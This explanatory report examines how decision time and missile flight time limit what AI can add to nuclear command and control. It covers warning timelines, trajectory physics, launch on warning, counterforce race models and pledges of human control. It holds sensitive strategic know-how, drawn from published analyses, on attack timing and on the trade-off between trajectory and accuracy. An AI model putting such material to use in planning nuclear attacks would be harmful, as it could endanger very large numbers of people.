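# How decision time and weapon delivery time limit the value of AI in nuclear command and control

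## What does it mean for time to limit AI in nuclear command and control?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that warn of attack, support a leader's decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. Every state with nuclear weapons has some version of it. American commanders have said openly that they want artificial intelligence in theirs, largely because software can sift sensor data, compare options and route messages in seconds, while a staff may need minutes or hours.

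Using a nuclear weapon takes time to decide and time to deliver, and AI in NC3 can shorten only the first. Once a ballistic missile has left its silo, its flight time depends on distance and trajectory, and an intercontinental missile needs roughly half an hour. How much a state gains from AI therefore depends on whether it is limited by decision time or delivery time. This matters both when a state tries to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them and when it must respond to an attack.

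### From warning to order

The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review gives nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) five functions: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, holding the conference in which the president decides, passing on and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces (listed in Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*).

In the American system, satellites with infrared sensors first detect the heat of a rocket launch, and ground radars then track the rising objects. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says the system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, so one faulty satellite cannot trigger an alert by itself. Software works out where and when each missile will land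 and checks the tracks against intelligence databases. Officers in a command centre review the result and, if they find it credible, pass it to the president, who confers with advisers and chooses a response option or none. Any order then goes out as an authenticated message to missile crews, bombers and submarines. In some scenarios, all of this must happen within minutes.

India and Pakistan give the decision to use nuclear weapons to collective bodies led by their prime ministers, while the United States and Russia concentrate it in one person.

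The designers of NC3 have to ensure that the weapons always work as ordered and never work without an order, which Hays calls the "always/never rule". Speed and automation mostly help with the first requirement, but much of the worry about AI is that weapons might work without an order.

Decision support informs a leader's choice or carries it out afterwards, while launch authority is the power to make that choice. Saltini and colleagues describe several kinds of automated decision support already in use, none of which can order a launch: algorithms that characterise a threat from raw sensor feeds, systems that automatically report the readiness of forces, software that shows leaders their options and the consequences, and programs that write the launch message once a human has decided.

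In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, doubts that this line is as clear in a crisis as it is on paper. He points out that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems, well outside NC3, can shape what leaders believe about a threat without their knowing that AI was involved. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, makes this worse. Shanahan expects it to be strongest when time is short and the situation is ambiguous. A president with sole launch authority could still be relying on an account of the threat that nobody had checked.

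### Five terms from nuclear strategy

Counterforce means attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, such as missile silos, rather than its cities or industry. Its usual purpose is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy can do in a nuclear war by destroying its weapons before use or intercepting them in flight. If a state destroys 80 of an enemy's 100 missiles on the ground and shoots down another five, it has limited the damage, but the remaining 15 can still cause a catastrophe.

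A second strike is retaliation with forces that have survived a nuclear attack, for example when a submarine fires missiles from the open ocean after enemy warheads have wrecked the silos at home. Launch on warning, also called launch under attack, means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive. For example, a president could order the missiles in silos launched while the incoming warheads were still over the Arctic.

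Strategic stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Two states have a good deal of stability if neither can destroy the other's missile submarines, because whichever strikes first will still suffer retaliation.

Time matters much more to a state that plans to launch on warning, because it must decide before the incoming weapons arrive, than to a state with a secure second strike, which can wait. That ability to wait is a major source of stability.

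### A chain with one slow step

Decision time (D) runs from the first usable information to a missile's launch. It covers assessment, deliberation, orders and launch preparation. Deliberation time is the part in which the leader weighs options. Delivery time (F) runs from a weapon's launch to its detonation, which for a missile is its flight time. An attack takes D + F in total.

Suppose, for illustration, that D and F are 30 minutes each, so the attack takes an hour. Software that halves D cuts the total to 45 minutes, and perfect software, which brings D to zero, cuts it to 30. No further improvement in sensors, planning or communications can reduce the total below F.

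Saving minutes may also be worth nothing. What counts is whether the saving changes the outcome, and that depends on a deadline. The binding constraint is the step whose shortening would change the outcome, while shortening the others would not. Take an enemy missile on a truck, which a satellite spots while it is parked:

- If the truck drives off after 25 minutes, a missile with a 30-minute flight arrives too late even if nobody spends a second deciding. Delivery is the binding constraint, and AI that speeds up decisions adds nothing.
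- If the truck stays for 45 minutes, the original hour is too long, but cutting D to 15 minutes is enough. With the flight time fixed, deciding is the binding constraint, and AI could make the difference between a hit and an empty road.
- If the truck stays for three hours, the slow process works as well as the fast one.

So one has to know how long the target can still be hit, as well as whether flight or the decision takes longer. The flight time, F, is fixed only for a given weapon in a given place. A state can shorten it by firing from closer or by using a depressed trajectory, a low, flat missile path that takes less time but reduces range and accuracy.

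A state under attack can launch on warning only if its reaction time, R, is shorter than the flight time of the attacker's missiles, F. R runs from the attacker's launch until the defender's own missiles are safely away. If AI cuts a minute from data processing, the leader could spend that minute thinking without lengthening R. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists this as one of the stabilising uses of AI, since early-warning systems that process satellite and radar data faster could leave decision-makers more time.

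### Weapon speed and decision speed

Much writing on military AI treats speed itself as the danger. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, a study for philanthropic donors, lists faster decision-making as a strategic risk of AI-enabled warfare, alongside automation bias and accidents in complex systems. In the extreme case, a "flash war", automated systems on two sides react to each other and escalate before anyone can intervene.

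Whether machine-speed escalation can happen depends on whether the decision or the weapon's delivery takes longer. It is to be expected where the decision takes longer, as in a cyberattack, whose effects can arrive almost at once. Removing the human then speeds up the whole exchange. With long-range nuclear missiles, delivery takes longer. There is a delay between warning and impact, and automating the decision does not remove it.

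A state under nuclear attack has little reason to respond faster than the incoming weapons force it to. A faster response helps only if it saves forces that the attack would otherwise destroy or makes retaliation more effective. Against a limited strike, the defender will probably want to slow escalation and protect what it has. Against an all-out disarming strike, retaliation is the main option left, but a force that can survive the attack can carry it out later. Responding early also risks acting on a false warning.

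This argument seems right for a state with submarines at sea, but much weaker for one whose missiles are mostly in silos the enemy can hit, because that state loses forces by waiting. The argument also assumes that the state gets warning of an attack. An attacker with exceptional stealth and deception, able to disable many targets at once, could remove the delay the argument depends on. Faster conflicts elsewhere can also affect nuclear forces, even if missiles are slow to arrive. A cyber operation running at machine speed might accidentally enter a network that NC3 depends on, and the other side might interpret the intrusion as preparation for a first strike.

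### What AI does in NC3 now

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that automated missile early-warning systems have long used fixed rules to recognise a launch and pass the warning to human operators for validation. The recent interest is in machine learning, which finds patterns in data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote.

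The clearest working example is in sensor fusion, the merging of data from many instruments into one picture. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a system at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to feed separate systems, so operators can assess threats faster. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) suggests that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present what they detect.

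AI may save the most time in planning. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) quotes General Anthony Cotton, who headed US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces. Cotton said that if a president asked for a plan, he would like to provide options in a couple of minutes, when it might otherwise take a couple of hours. Taken literally, that would remove nearly two hours from D and nothing from F, but Cotton was describing a wish, and no test results support it.

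Other officers whom Trevithick quotes want AI for different jobs. Major General Ty Neuman wants it to find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces, through networks that an enemy may have partly compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose would use it to predict equipment faults and schedule maintenance, and the article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also names planning and predictive maintenance as promising areas. Maintenance makes the equipment more likely to work when it is needed, but it shortens neither D nor F.

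It is hard to establish how much of this is in use, because governments keep large parts of NC3 secret. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they had to draw inferences from open sources, and some of those inferences have weak support. They expect AI in a new US Navy data link, although the maker's description does not mention any. They also treat the work of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear laboratories as a sign that integration is probably under way, but those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the command system.

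Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. For the United States, that is hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's statement to the Senate six months earlier, in which it looked forward to adopting machine learning "into the nuclear systems architecture". By September 2026, Kimball (2026) had written in an editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to put AI into nuclear command, but the editorial identified no nuclear programme. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) gives a more specific and less alarming account. It finds that AI for nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon than AI for intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work, though some nuclear work, such as AI for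 NC3 cybersecurity, continues.

### Pledges of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged in a working paper for the United Nations to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but their statement is not binding. Russia was not a party to either text.

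The US Congress wrote into the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. In March 2025, US Strategic Command promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to starting or ending nuclear use.

Under these pledges a person has to decide, so decision time, D, cannot fall to zero, however fast the software becomes. The pledges do not specify a minimum time. The word "informing" in the Strategic Command statement could be read to cover sensor fusion and drafting options, but the same statement also promises that AI will accelerate human decisions. Kimball complains that "human in the loop" has no agreed definition and no enforcement mechanism.

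In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

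Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. His remarks, as reported by Reuters in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), do not mention nuclear weapons. The understanding is broader than the 2024 one but less definite about nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen noted a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

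None of this amounts to a formal commitment. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own but have not formally renounced one. The older treaty process for making such commitments is in poor shape. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document.

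The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Compliance would be hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no means of verifying human control over one another's weapons. An outsider probably could not tell whether a leader had deliberated for ten minutes or approved a machine's recommendation in ten seconds.

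## Where do the minutes go between a missile launch and its impact?

An American president would probably have less than ten minutes to deliberate if Russia fired missiles at the United States. The missiles would take about half an hour to arrive, and most of that time would go to detecting them, assessing the threat, reaching the president and getting American missiles out of their silos.

The most detailed public timeline comes from Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, follows a Russian attack minute by minute, for a president who decides to launch on warning:

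| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plumes and send the data to warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff contact the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences |
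| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates; from minute 10 to 15, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon's command centre writes and sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order and prepare the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | The missiles leave their silos |
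| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

In this timeline the reaction time, R, is 27 minutes and the flight time, F, is 27 to 30. The last American missile therefore leaves its silo at most three minutes before the first warhead lands. Decision time, D, starts when the satellites detect the launch and lasts 21 minutes for the first American missile to leave and 26 for the last.

American submarines do not face this deadline. In Blair's account, they start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when Russian warheads are already landing. Bombers first release their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the launch. Blair also warns that cruise missiles fired from quiet Russian submarines near the coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. Faster processing does not help against a weapon that no sensor has detected.

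The United States could have a faster warning system if it accepted more false alarms. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a redacted 2011 Strategic Command document that sets different standards for regional and strategic warning. Missiles fired at forces in a region may land within minutes, so commanders there accept more false reports to get warning sooner. For an attack on North America, the command wanted unambiguous warning, with "little room for error". In keeping with the two-sensor rule, it rated its coverage by whether infrared satellites and ground radars could both detect a launch. Hayes acknowledges that newer instructions may have replaced this one.

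### How long would the president have?

Blair's timeline gives the president seven minutes to decide. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis's timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, gives "at best 2-3 minutes". Both assume a flight of about 30 minutes, so they must disagree about how long the other steps take, with Blair allowing about 23 minutes and Lewis 27 or 28.

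Lewis's and Blair's estimates probably differ because they assume the president starts deciding at different times. Lewis subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is under way, including ruling out a false alarm. Blair assumes the president starts at minute 10, mostly on satellite evidence, while the radars are still confirming the attack. If the president waited until minute 15 for that confirmation, Blair's figures would leave two minutes, very close to Lewis's estimate. Blair's seven minutes also include updates from briefers, so the president would not spend all of them weighing options.

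In an older NTI brief, Brown gives a higher figure. He quotes a 2012 Global Zero commission that gave the president "at most twelve minutes". He puts the launch process at two minutes for a silo missile and twelve for a submarine missile, which leaves 28 or 18 minutes of a 30-minute flight for all the earlier steps. Blair also allows silo crews two minutes, but adds five for the whole force to launch. Blair's count suits launch on warning better, because the missiles must leave their silos before the incoming warheads arrive.

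All three estimates are for cases where procedures go roughly to plan. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time, both in exercises and in real events. In a real attack, the president might have less time than even the lowest estimate, or might have the estimated time but have to decide without those advisers.

### Why the flight takes about half an hour

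A ballistic missile's engines burn only at the start of its flight. Blair puts this phase at four to seven minutes for a Russian missile, and a technical supplement from the American Physical Society (2025) gives about 289 seconds for North Korea's Hwasong-15. After that the warhead coasts under gravity, and air resistance slows it near the end. Its speed and direction when the engines stop determine where and when it lands.

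A simple formula shows what a state can change over shorter distances. Ignoring air and the curvature of the Earth, a warhead that covers a distance X takes a time

T = √(2X tan θ / g)

where θ is the angle of its path above the horizontal at the start and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The speed it needs is

v = √(gX / sin 2θ)

For a given distance, the launch angle determines the speed a warhead needs and how long it takes to arrive. An angle of 45 degrees requires the least speed. To cover 3,000 km at that angle, a warhead needs a speed of 5.4 km per second and takes 13 minutes. At 20 degrees, it needs 6.8 km per second and takes just under 8 minutes.

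Saving those five minutes takes 25 percent more speed. Wright and Tracy (2023) point out in *Hypersonic Weapons* that a rocket's mass grows exponentially with the speed it has to reach. With the exhaust speed they assume, 2.8 km per second, the extra speed in this example would make the rocket at least 60 percent heavier for the same warhead.

The formula is inaccurate over intercontinental distances because the Earth curves away beneath the warhead, but orbital speed gives a rough minimum flight time. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so it covers 10,000 km, a quarter of the way round, in about 22 minutes. A warhead moving any faster would climb away from the Earth unless something pushed it down. A missile that reached orbital speed and stayed low would therefore save only about eight minutes of a 30-minute flight.

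Real intercontinental missiles go much higher, because a high arc needs less speed. In *Minuteman Trajectory Simulation* (2016), an American Minuteman I on a maximum-range flight climbs to 886 nautical miles (about 1,640 km) and begins to re-enter the atmosphere just over 35 minutes after launch. The usual figure of 30 minutes is a round number for typical distances, and the longest flights take longer.

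A missile's trajectory affects its flight time as much as the distance does. In a 2017 test, North Korea fired a Hwasong-15 almost straight up, and it flew for 53 minutes but landed only about 950 km away.

### Shorter flights from submarines

A submarine can shorten a missile's flight by firing from closer or by using a lower, "depressed" trajectory. In *Depressed Trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) used a computer model to calculate flight times for the American Trident II, a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). On its most efficient trajectory, the missile takes 29.2 minutes to cover 7,400 km and 12.5 minutes to cover 1,850 km. On a depressed trajectory, it covers 1,850 km in about 7 minutes and 3,000 km in about 10.

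Warheads are less accurate on depressed trajectories. A warhead on a depressed trajectory enters the atmosphere at an angle of 5 to 10 degrees, compared with about 40 on an efficient trajectory of the same length. It therefore travels through much more air, where winds, variations in air density and small irregularities in its own shape push it off course. Gronlund and Wright estimate the error in range at 0.13 km on the standard 7,400 km flight, and at about 0.8 km to more than 7 km on the depressed 1,850 km flights, depending on how flat the path is.

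The flattest paths offer little advantage. Lowering the peak of the 1,850 km flight from 150 km to 60 km saves only 0.3 minutes, because drag slows the missile, and makes the range error about six times larger. A state could instead remove seven of the missile's eight warheads. This would shorten the 3,000 km flight by about a minute and a half, to 8.8 minutes, but give up most of the missile's firepower.

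A warhead that misses by a few kilometres can still wreck parked bombers, but destroying a missile silo takes much greater accuracy. Gronlund and Wright conclude that depressed trajectories could threaten bomber bases up to about 2,000 km from the launching submarine, and possibly up to 3,000 km. To hit silos or buried command centres, the warhead would have to steer itself during re-entry.

On Blair's timeline, a missile with a seven-minute flight would land before the president's briefing began at minute 9. Gronlund and Wright estimated that the United States would need about 10 minutes after a submarine launch to fire its silo missiles, assuming no time for deciding and probably no confirmation from radar. AI could not make launch on warning work against such an attack. But weapons that arrive this early are poor at destroying silos, so most silo missiles would probably survive. It is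 harder to judge whether leaders could still send an order, because Gronlund and Wright could not estimate the damage to command links, partly because little about those links is public.

A decade earlier, American intelligence had thought Soviet attacks of this kind unlikely. In the CIA's *Depressed Trajectories*, a memorandum of August 1982, analysts concluded that no Soviet submarine missile then in service could fly such a path without extensive modification or a new design. They gave several reasons:

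- The flight computer of the oldest missile, the SS-N-6, had one steering programme permanently stored in it.
- The SS-N-8 corrected its aim by sighting a star during flight. Even with new steering, the time this took would have kept its shortest flight above nine minutes.
- A shallow re-entry would heat the inside of a Soviet warhead by as much as 57 degrees Celsius. The analysts believed that Soviet designers allowed no more than 5.
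- The SS-N-8 submarines needed four to seven minutes to fire all their missiles, which would have used up most of the time gained.

The CIA also noted that Soviet designers were moving towards long-range missiles, which let submarines stay in safer waters near home. If the Soviet Union wanted shorter flights, the analysts expected it to move a few submarines closer and use ordinary trajectories. The two more modern missiles would then have taken about 13 to 15 minutes at their shortest efficient ranges.

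Gronlund and Wright were more worried, and judged that existing American and former Soviet missiles could threaten bomber bases this way. The two studies differ partly because the CIA examined what Soviet missiles could do as built, while Gronlund and Wright modelled the best American missile and scaled the accuracy results to others. Gronlund and Wright accepted that reprogramming the guidance of former Soviet missiles might be harder. According to both studies, a state would probably test such flights first, and other countries could observe the tests. Gronlund and Wright proposed banning such tests.

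### Hypersonic gliders

A hypersonic glide vehicle rides a rocket to high speed, then glides through the upper atmosphere without power. Intercontinental ballistic warheads are also hypersonic, so the glider's reputation for speed is somewhat misleading. Wright and Tracy found that a steerable warhead on a depressed trajectory can reach its target sooner than a glider because the warhead meets less drag.

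By their figures, drag means that a glider must start at about Mach 13 to still be moving at Mach 10, ten times the speed of sound, after gliding for 1,000 km. That glide takes roughly five minutes. The American HTV-2, a test glider designed for speeds above Mach 20, had a planned flight of about 7,600 km. That distance would take 21 minutes at a constant Mach 20, or 6 km per second, but a glider loses speed on the way. This may well be quicker than an ordinary ballistic flight, but F is still in the tens of minutes.

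Gliders may reduce warning time more than delivery time. Satellites can detect the rocket that launches a glider, just as they detect a ballistic missile. But the shorter-range gliders that Wright and Tracy studied fly at heights of 30 to 40 km, and ground radars would detect them at a distance of about 400 km or somewhat more. At Mach 10, a glider covers 400 km in a little over two minutes. In Blair's timeline, radars begin to detect a ballistic attack 17 to 20 minutes before impact. A state that insists on radar confirmation before it launches could therefore lose most of its useful warning time, even if the glider is no faster than a ballistic missile.

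### Which steps could AI shorten?

AI can help most in the first ten minutes of Blair's timeline. Warning teams take three minutes to make their first assessment, staff take up to five to reach the president and advisers, and the briefing takes one. Software that merges sensor data could speed up the assessment. Hayes infers that warning centres have used officers called "walkers" to carry information between consoles and reconcile it, and he sees them as a forerunner of AI support. Software cannot make the president answer the phone sooner, but it could have the briefing ready by then.

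A president with seven minutes to decide chooses among existing plans, so the faster planning that General Cotton hoped for would help less here than in a crisis that lasts for days, when a leader might ask for a new plan.

Several steps would take about as long as before, however good the software became:

- Sensors have to wait for something to detect. A ground radar cannot pick up a missile until it rises above the horizon, and an imaging satellite in low orbit cannot photograph a place until it next passes over, a wait known as the revisit time.
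- People have to authenticate the order. The president proves his or her identity, and the crews then check that the message is genuine. A computer could compare the codes instantly, but the purpose of the step is to have people do it.
- The missiles have to leave their silos. Blair allows five minutes for this, on a schedule programmed in advance.
- The incoming warheads keep to their flight time, as would any American missiles fired in reply.

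Writing and sending the order takes about two minutes. The message is very short, so AI could probably save only seconds unless it also removed a human check, and militaries can remove checks without AI. In the instruction that Hayes analyses, for example, operators of regional warning systems had to take two separate actions to release a missile report, but a site commander could reduce this to one in a crisis.

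The radar horizon limits the value of a faster first assessment. Suppose software cut the time from detection to briefing to two minutes. A president willing to act on satellite evidence alone would gain seven minutes, but one who wanted radar confirmation would still have to wait until at least minute 10. The second president would benefit from faster work between minutes 10 and 15, when warning teams turn radar tracks into a confirmed attack. If AI cut those five minutes to one, the time left for deliberation after confirmation would grow from two minutes to six. The real gain could be much smaller, because it is not publicly known how much of the five minutes is analysis and how much is waiting for more missiles to come into view.

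A few minutes saved by AI can be a small share of a missile's flight time but a large addition to the president's time to deliberate. Suppose an assessment takes 6 minutes, the president then has 3 minutes to deliberate, and the incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive. If AI halved the assessment time, it would save 3 minutes, which is a tenth of the flight time but would double the president's deliberation time. The same saving would add 43 percent to Blair's 7 minutes of deliberation and 25 percent to Brown's 12.

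Saving 3 minutes does not help a submarine commander who can fire hours later. For a state planning its own attack with a missile that takes half an hour to arrive, it shortens an hour-long process by 5 percent, which would not necessarily destroy more enemy weapons. The leader under attack has the most to gain, provided the leader can trust the faster assessment.

### Warning times in Russia and China

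Less is public about Russia's timeline. According to Brown, American intercontinental missiles would take under 30 minutes to reach Russia, about the same as in the other direction. Submarine missiles could arrive sooner. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing at minute 35 to 40 and their warheads land at minute 50 to 60, which implies flights of perhaps 15 to 20 minutes. Gronlund and Wright noted that in 1992 all the strategic bomber bases of the former Soviet states were within 2,200 km of a coast. Russian leaders may therefore have to plan for less time than the 30 minutes most often discussed in the United States.

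In January 1995, Russia's warning system reportedly mistook a research rocket, launched from Norway to study the northern lights, for a missile. Officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the case used to command nuclear forces. Washington and Moscow later planned a joint centre for sharing launch data, but Brown recounts that it was never set up.

The Soviet Union had found another way to deal with short warning. In 1985 it deployed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that used missiles carrying radio equipment instead of warheads. These would fly over the damaged country and broadcast the launch order to any surviving intercontinental missiles. With such a system, the order can go out after the enemy's warheads land. However, the system does not protect the missiles themselves, so a state that relied on vulnerable silos would still have a reason to launch early.

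China is building the ability to launch on warning, which the Pentagon calls an "early warning counterstrike". The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) says that Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the attack. If those figures are right, China's first warning is about as fast as the American one. According to Blair, US satellites detect a launch after one minute and warning teams report after four.

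An alert at minute 4 of a 30-minute flight would leave 26 minutes for confirmation, deliberation, orders and launch. The Pentagon report does not estimate how Chinese leaders would divide that time, but it does describe progress in launching quickly. China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles, which crews do not have to fuel before launch, and in December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The Pentagon expects China to keep refining and practising the procedure for the rest of the decade. It also reports that corruption in procurement contributed to malfunctioning lids on some Chinese missile silos, and a stuck lid would prevent a launch however early the warning came.

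## Do faster decisions destroy more enemy missiles before they are fired?

A missile in a silo cannot move, so an attacker who knows its location only has to hit it before the enemy fires it. The attack takes D + F, where D is decision time and F is delivery time. It arrives in time if D + F is less than the time until the enemy fires. AI can reduce D, but whether this destroys more missiles depends on what prompts the enemy to fire.

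### If the enemy launches on warning

For an enemy that launches on warning, the clock starts when the attacker's missiles launch, at minute D. The attacker's warheads land at minute D + F, and the enemy's missiles are safely away at minute D + R. The attack catches them only if

D + F < D + R

D cancels, which leaves F < R. An attacker who decides in one minute does no better than one who takes a week.

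Delivery time can still change the result. In an American attack on Chinese silos, an alert would reach a Chinese command centre about four minutes after launch, by the Pentagon's figures. According to a 1975 RAND report released by the National Security Archive (2019), American silo missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch them. If Chinese missiles could do the same, R would be about 11 minutes plus however long the leaders deliberated.

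Glaser and Fetter (2016), two American scholars of nuclear strategy, estimate that China would have at most 30 minutes of warning, or about 15 if the missiles came from submarines. That would leave Chinese leaders roughly 19 minutes to deliberate in the first case and 4 in the second. If they took ten minutes to decide, China could launch its missiles before land-based missiles arrived, but not before submarine-launched ones did. Faster American decisions would change neither result. Faster Chinese processing could, because it shortens R, so here AI helps the defender.

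### If the enemy fires on its own schedule

An enemy might instead fire when its war plan calls for it, whether or not an attack is on the way. The numbers here are invented, to show how the race works. At minute zero the attacker learns that the enemy will fire all its missiles over the next S minutes, at times spread evenly over that period. Missiles that leave before minute D + F escape, and the attack catches the rest. The share it catches is

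1 − (D + F) / S

or zero if S is shorter than D + F.

| Enemy fires over | D = 15, F = 30 | D = 5, F = 30 | D = 0, F = 30 | D = 15, F = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 45 minutes | 0% | 22.2% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| 120 minutes | 62.5% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| 24 hours | 96.9% | 97.6% | 97.9% | 98.1% |

If the enemy fires its missiles over two hours, cutting the decision time D from 15 minutes to 5 raises the share destroyed before launch from 62.5 to 70.8 percent, or about eight more missiles out of 100. Even an instant decision would destroy only 75 percent, because the enemy fires a quarter of its missiles while the attacker's warheads are in flight. Cutting the flight time to 12 minutes while keeping D at 15 would destroy slightly more than an instant decision.

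In this formula, cutting a minute from D has the same effect as cutting a minute from F. Delivery limits the attacker more in these examples only because it takes longer.

The value of deciding ten minutes sooner depends heavily on how long the enemy takes to fire its missiles. If firing takes 24 hours, the saving adds less than one percentage point to the share destroyed before launch, because the slower attack already destroys nearly all of them. If firing takes 20 minutes, the saving adds nothing, because the attacker's weapons need 30 minutes to arrive. In this example, the gain is largest when firing takes 45 minutes, because the slower attack then arrives just as the last missile leaves. A shorter flight can also make faster decisions useful where they were useless before. With a 12-minute flight and a 20-minute firing period, an attacker who takes 15 minutes to decide destroys nothing,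 but one who takes 5 minutes destroys 15 percent of the missiles.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- The attacker knows where every silo is, has enough warheads for all of them, and never misses.
- All the attacker's missiles launch at minute D and land together.
- The enemy ignores the attack. If it launched on warning and R were shorter than F, the attack would catch nothing in any row of the table.
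- The missiles leave at an even rate. Real forces would more likely fire in a few large salvos. If the whole force leaves at one unknown moment within the two hours, 62.5 percent becomes the chance of catching all of it, and 37.5 percent the chance of catching none.

The model also assumes that some event triggers the decision. An attacker planning a surprise attack outside a crisis can deliberate for months beforehand, so D hardly matters. D matters more to a state that believes an enemy is about to fire, or has begun firing, and wants to destroy the missiles not yet launched. The minutes that AI saves are therefore most useful for pre-emption, where the warning might be wrong and checking it also takes time.

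Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, separates two standards for an attack on enemy nuclear weapons. A disarming strike has to destroy or disable every weapon, because a single surviving one could do unacceptable damage. Loss thinks AI helps too little in finding weapons to make leaders certain that a strike would get them all. An attack meant only to limit damage is less demanding, and leaders who thought a nuclear attack was imminent might settle for a capability that was "good enough".

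### The study that Congress ordered

In 2018 the US Congress asked for a study of how to give the president more time to decide on using nuclear weapons. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research centre, published it as *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019). The team reviewed official documents and earlier studies, then interviewed 33 experts, including retired heads of Strategic Command. They tested their ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises built around a plausible crisis.

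The results come from expert judgement rather than measurement, and Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective. They also say they would have liked to talk to more people from regional commands and intelligence agencies, and to more former political leaders.

They describe three circumstances in which the United States might want to use nuclear weapons promptly:

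- An enemy has used nuclear weapons in a regional war, and the United States wants to deter it from using more. This is the likeliest of the three. Pressure builds over hours or a few days, with no definite deadline.
- The United States wants to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before the enemy uses them. With clear warning of an enemy launch, the president might have minutes or hours. More often the intelligence would be ambiguous, and delay would simply raise the chance of further enemy strikes.
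- The United States wants to fire its own missiles before an attack destroys them. The president would have minutes. Chambers and colleagues consider this the least likely case.

The value of AI depends heavily on whether it saves minutes or hours. In the race model, saving ten minutes on an assessment helps mainly when the window is between about half an hour and a few hours, and Chambers and colleagues do not say how often a crisis would produce such a window. If the president has two days, saving ten hours of staff work might still help a lot.

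They are more definite about which enemies the United States might try to disarm. The most likely is a state with a medium-sized and not very sophisticated force, such as North Korea. If a war escalated, American leaders might decide that relying on deterrence had become too risky and try to destroy as much of the North Korean force as possible. They might consider using nuclear weapons if they doubted that conventional strikes and missile defences would be enough, most likely after North Korea had used some of its own.

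Russia and China have forces that would survive an attack well and could get through American missile defences, so a large counterforce strike on either would most likely bring far greater losses than the interests at stake could justify. Chambers and colleagues make two exceptions. The United States might attack part of a force, such as China's remaining shorter-range nuclear missiles after a Chinese nuclear strike in a war over Taiwan. It might also try to destroy as much of the enemy's force as it could if it had already lost millions of people and expected more strikes that it could not deter.

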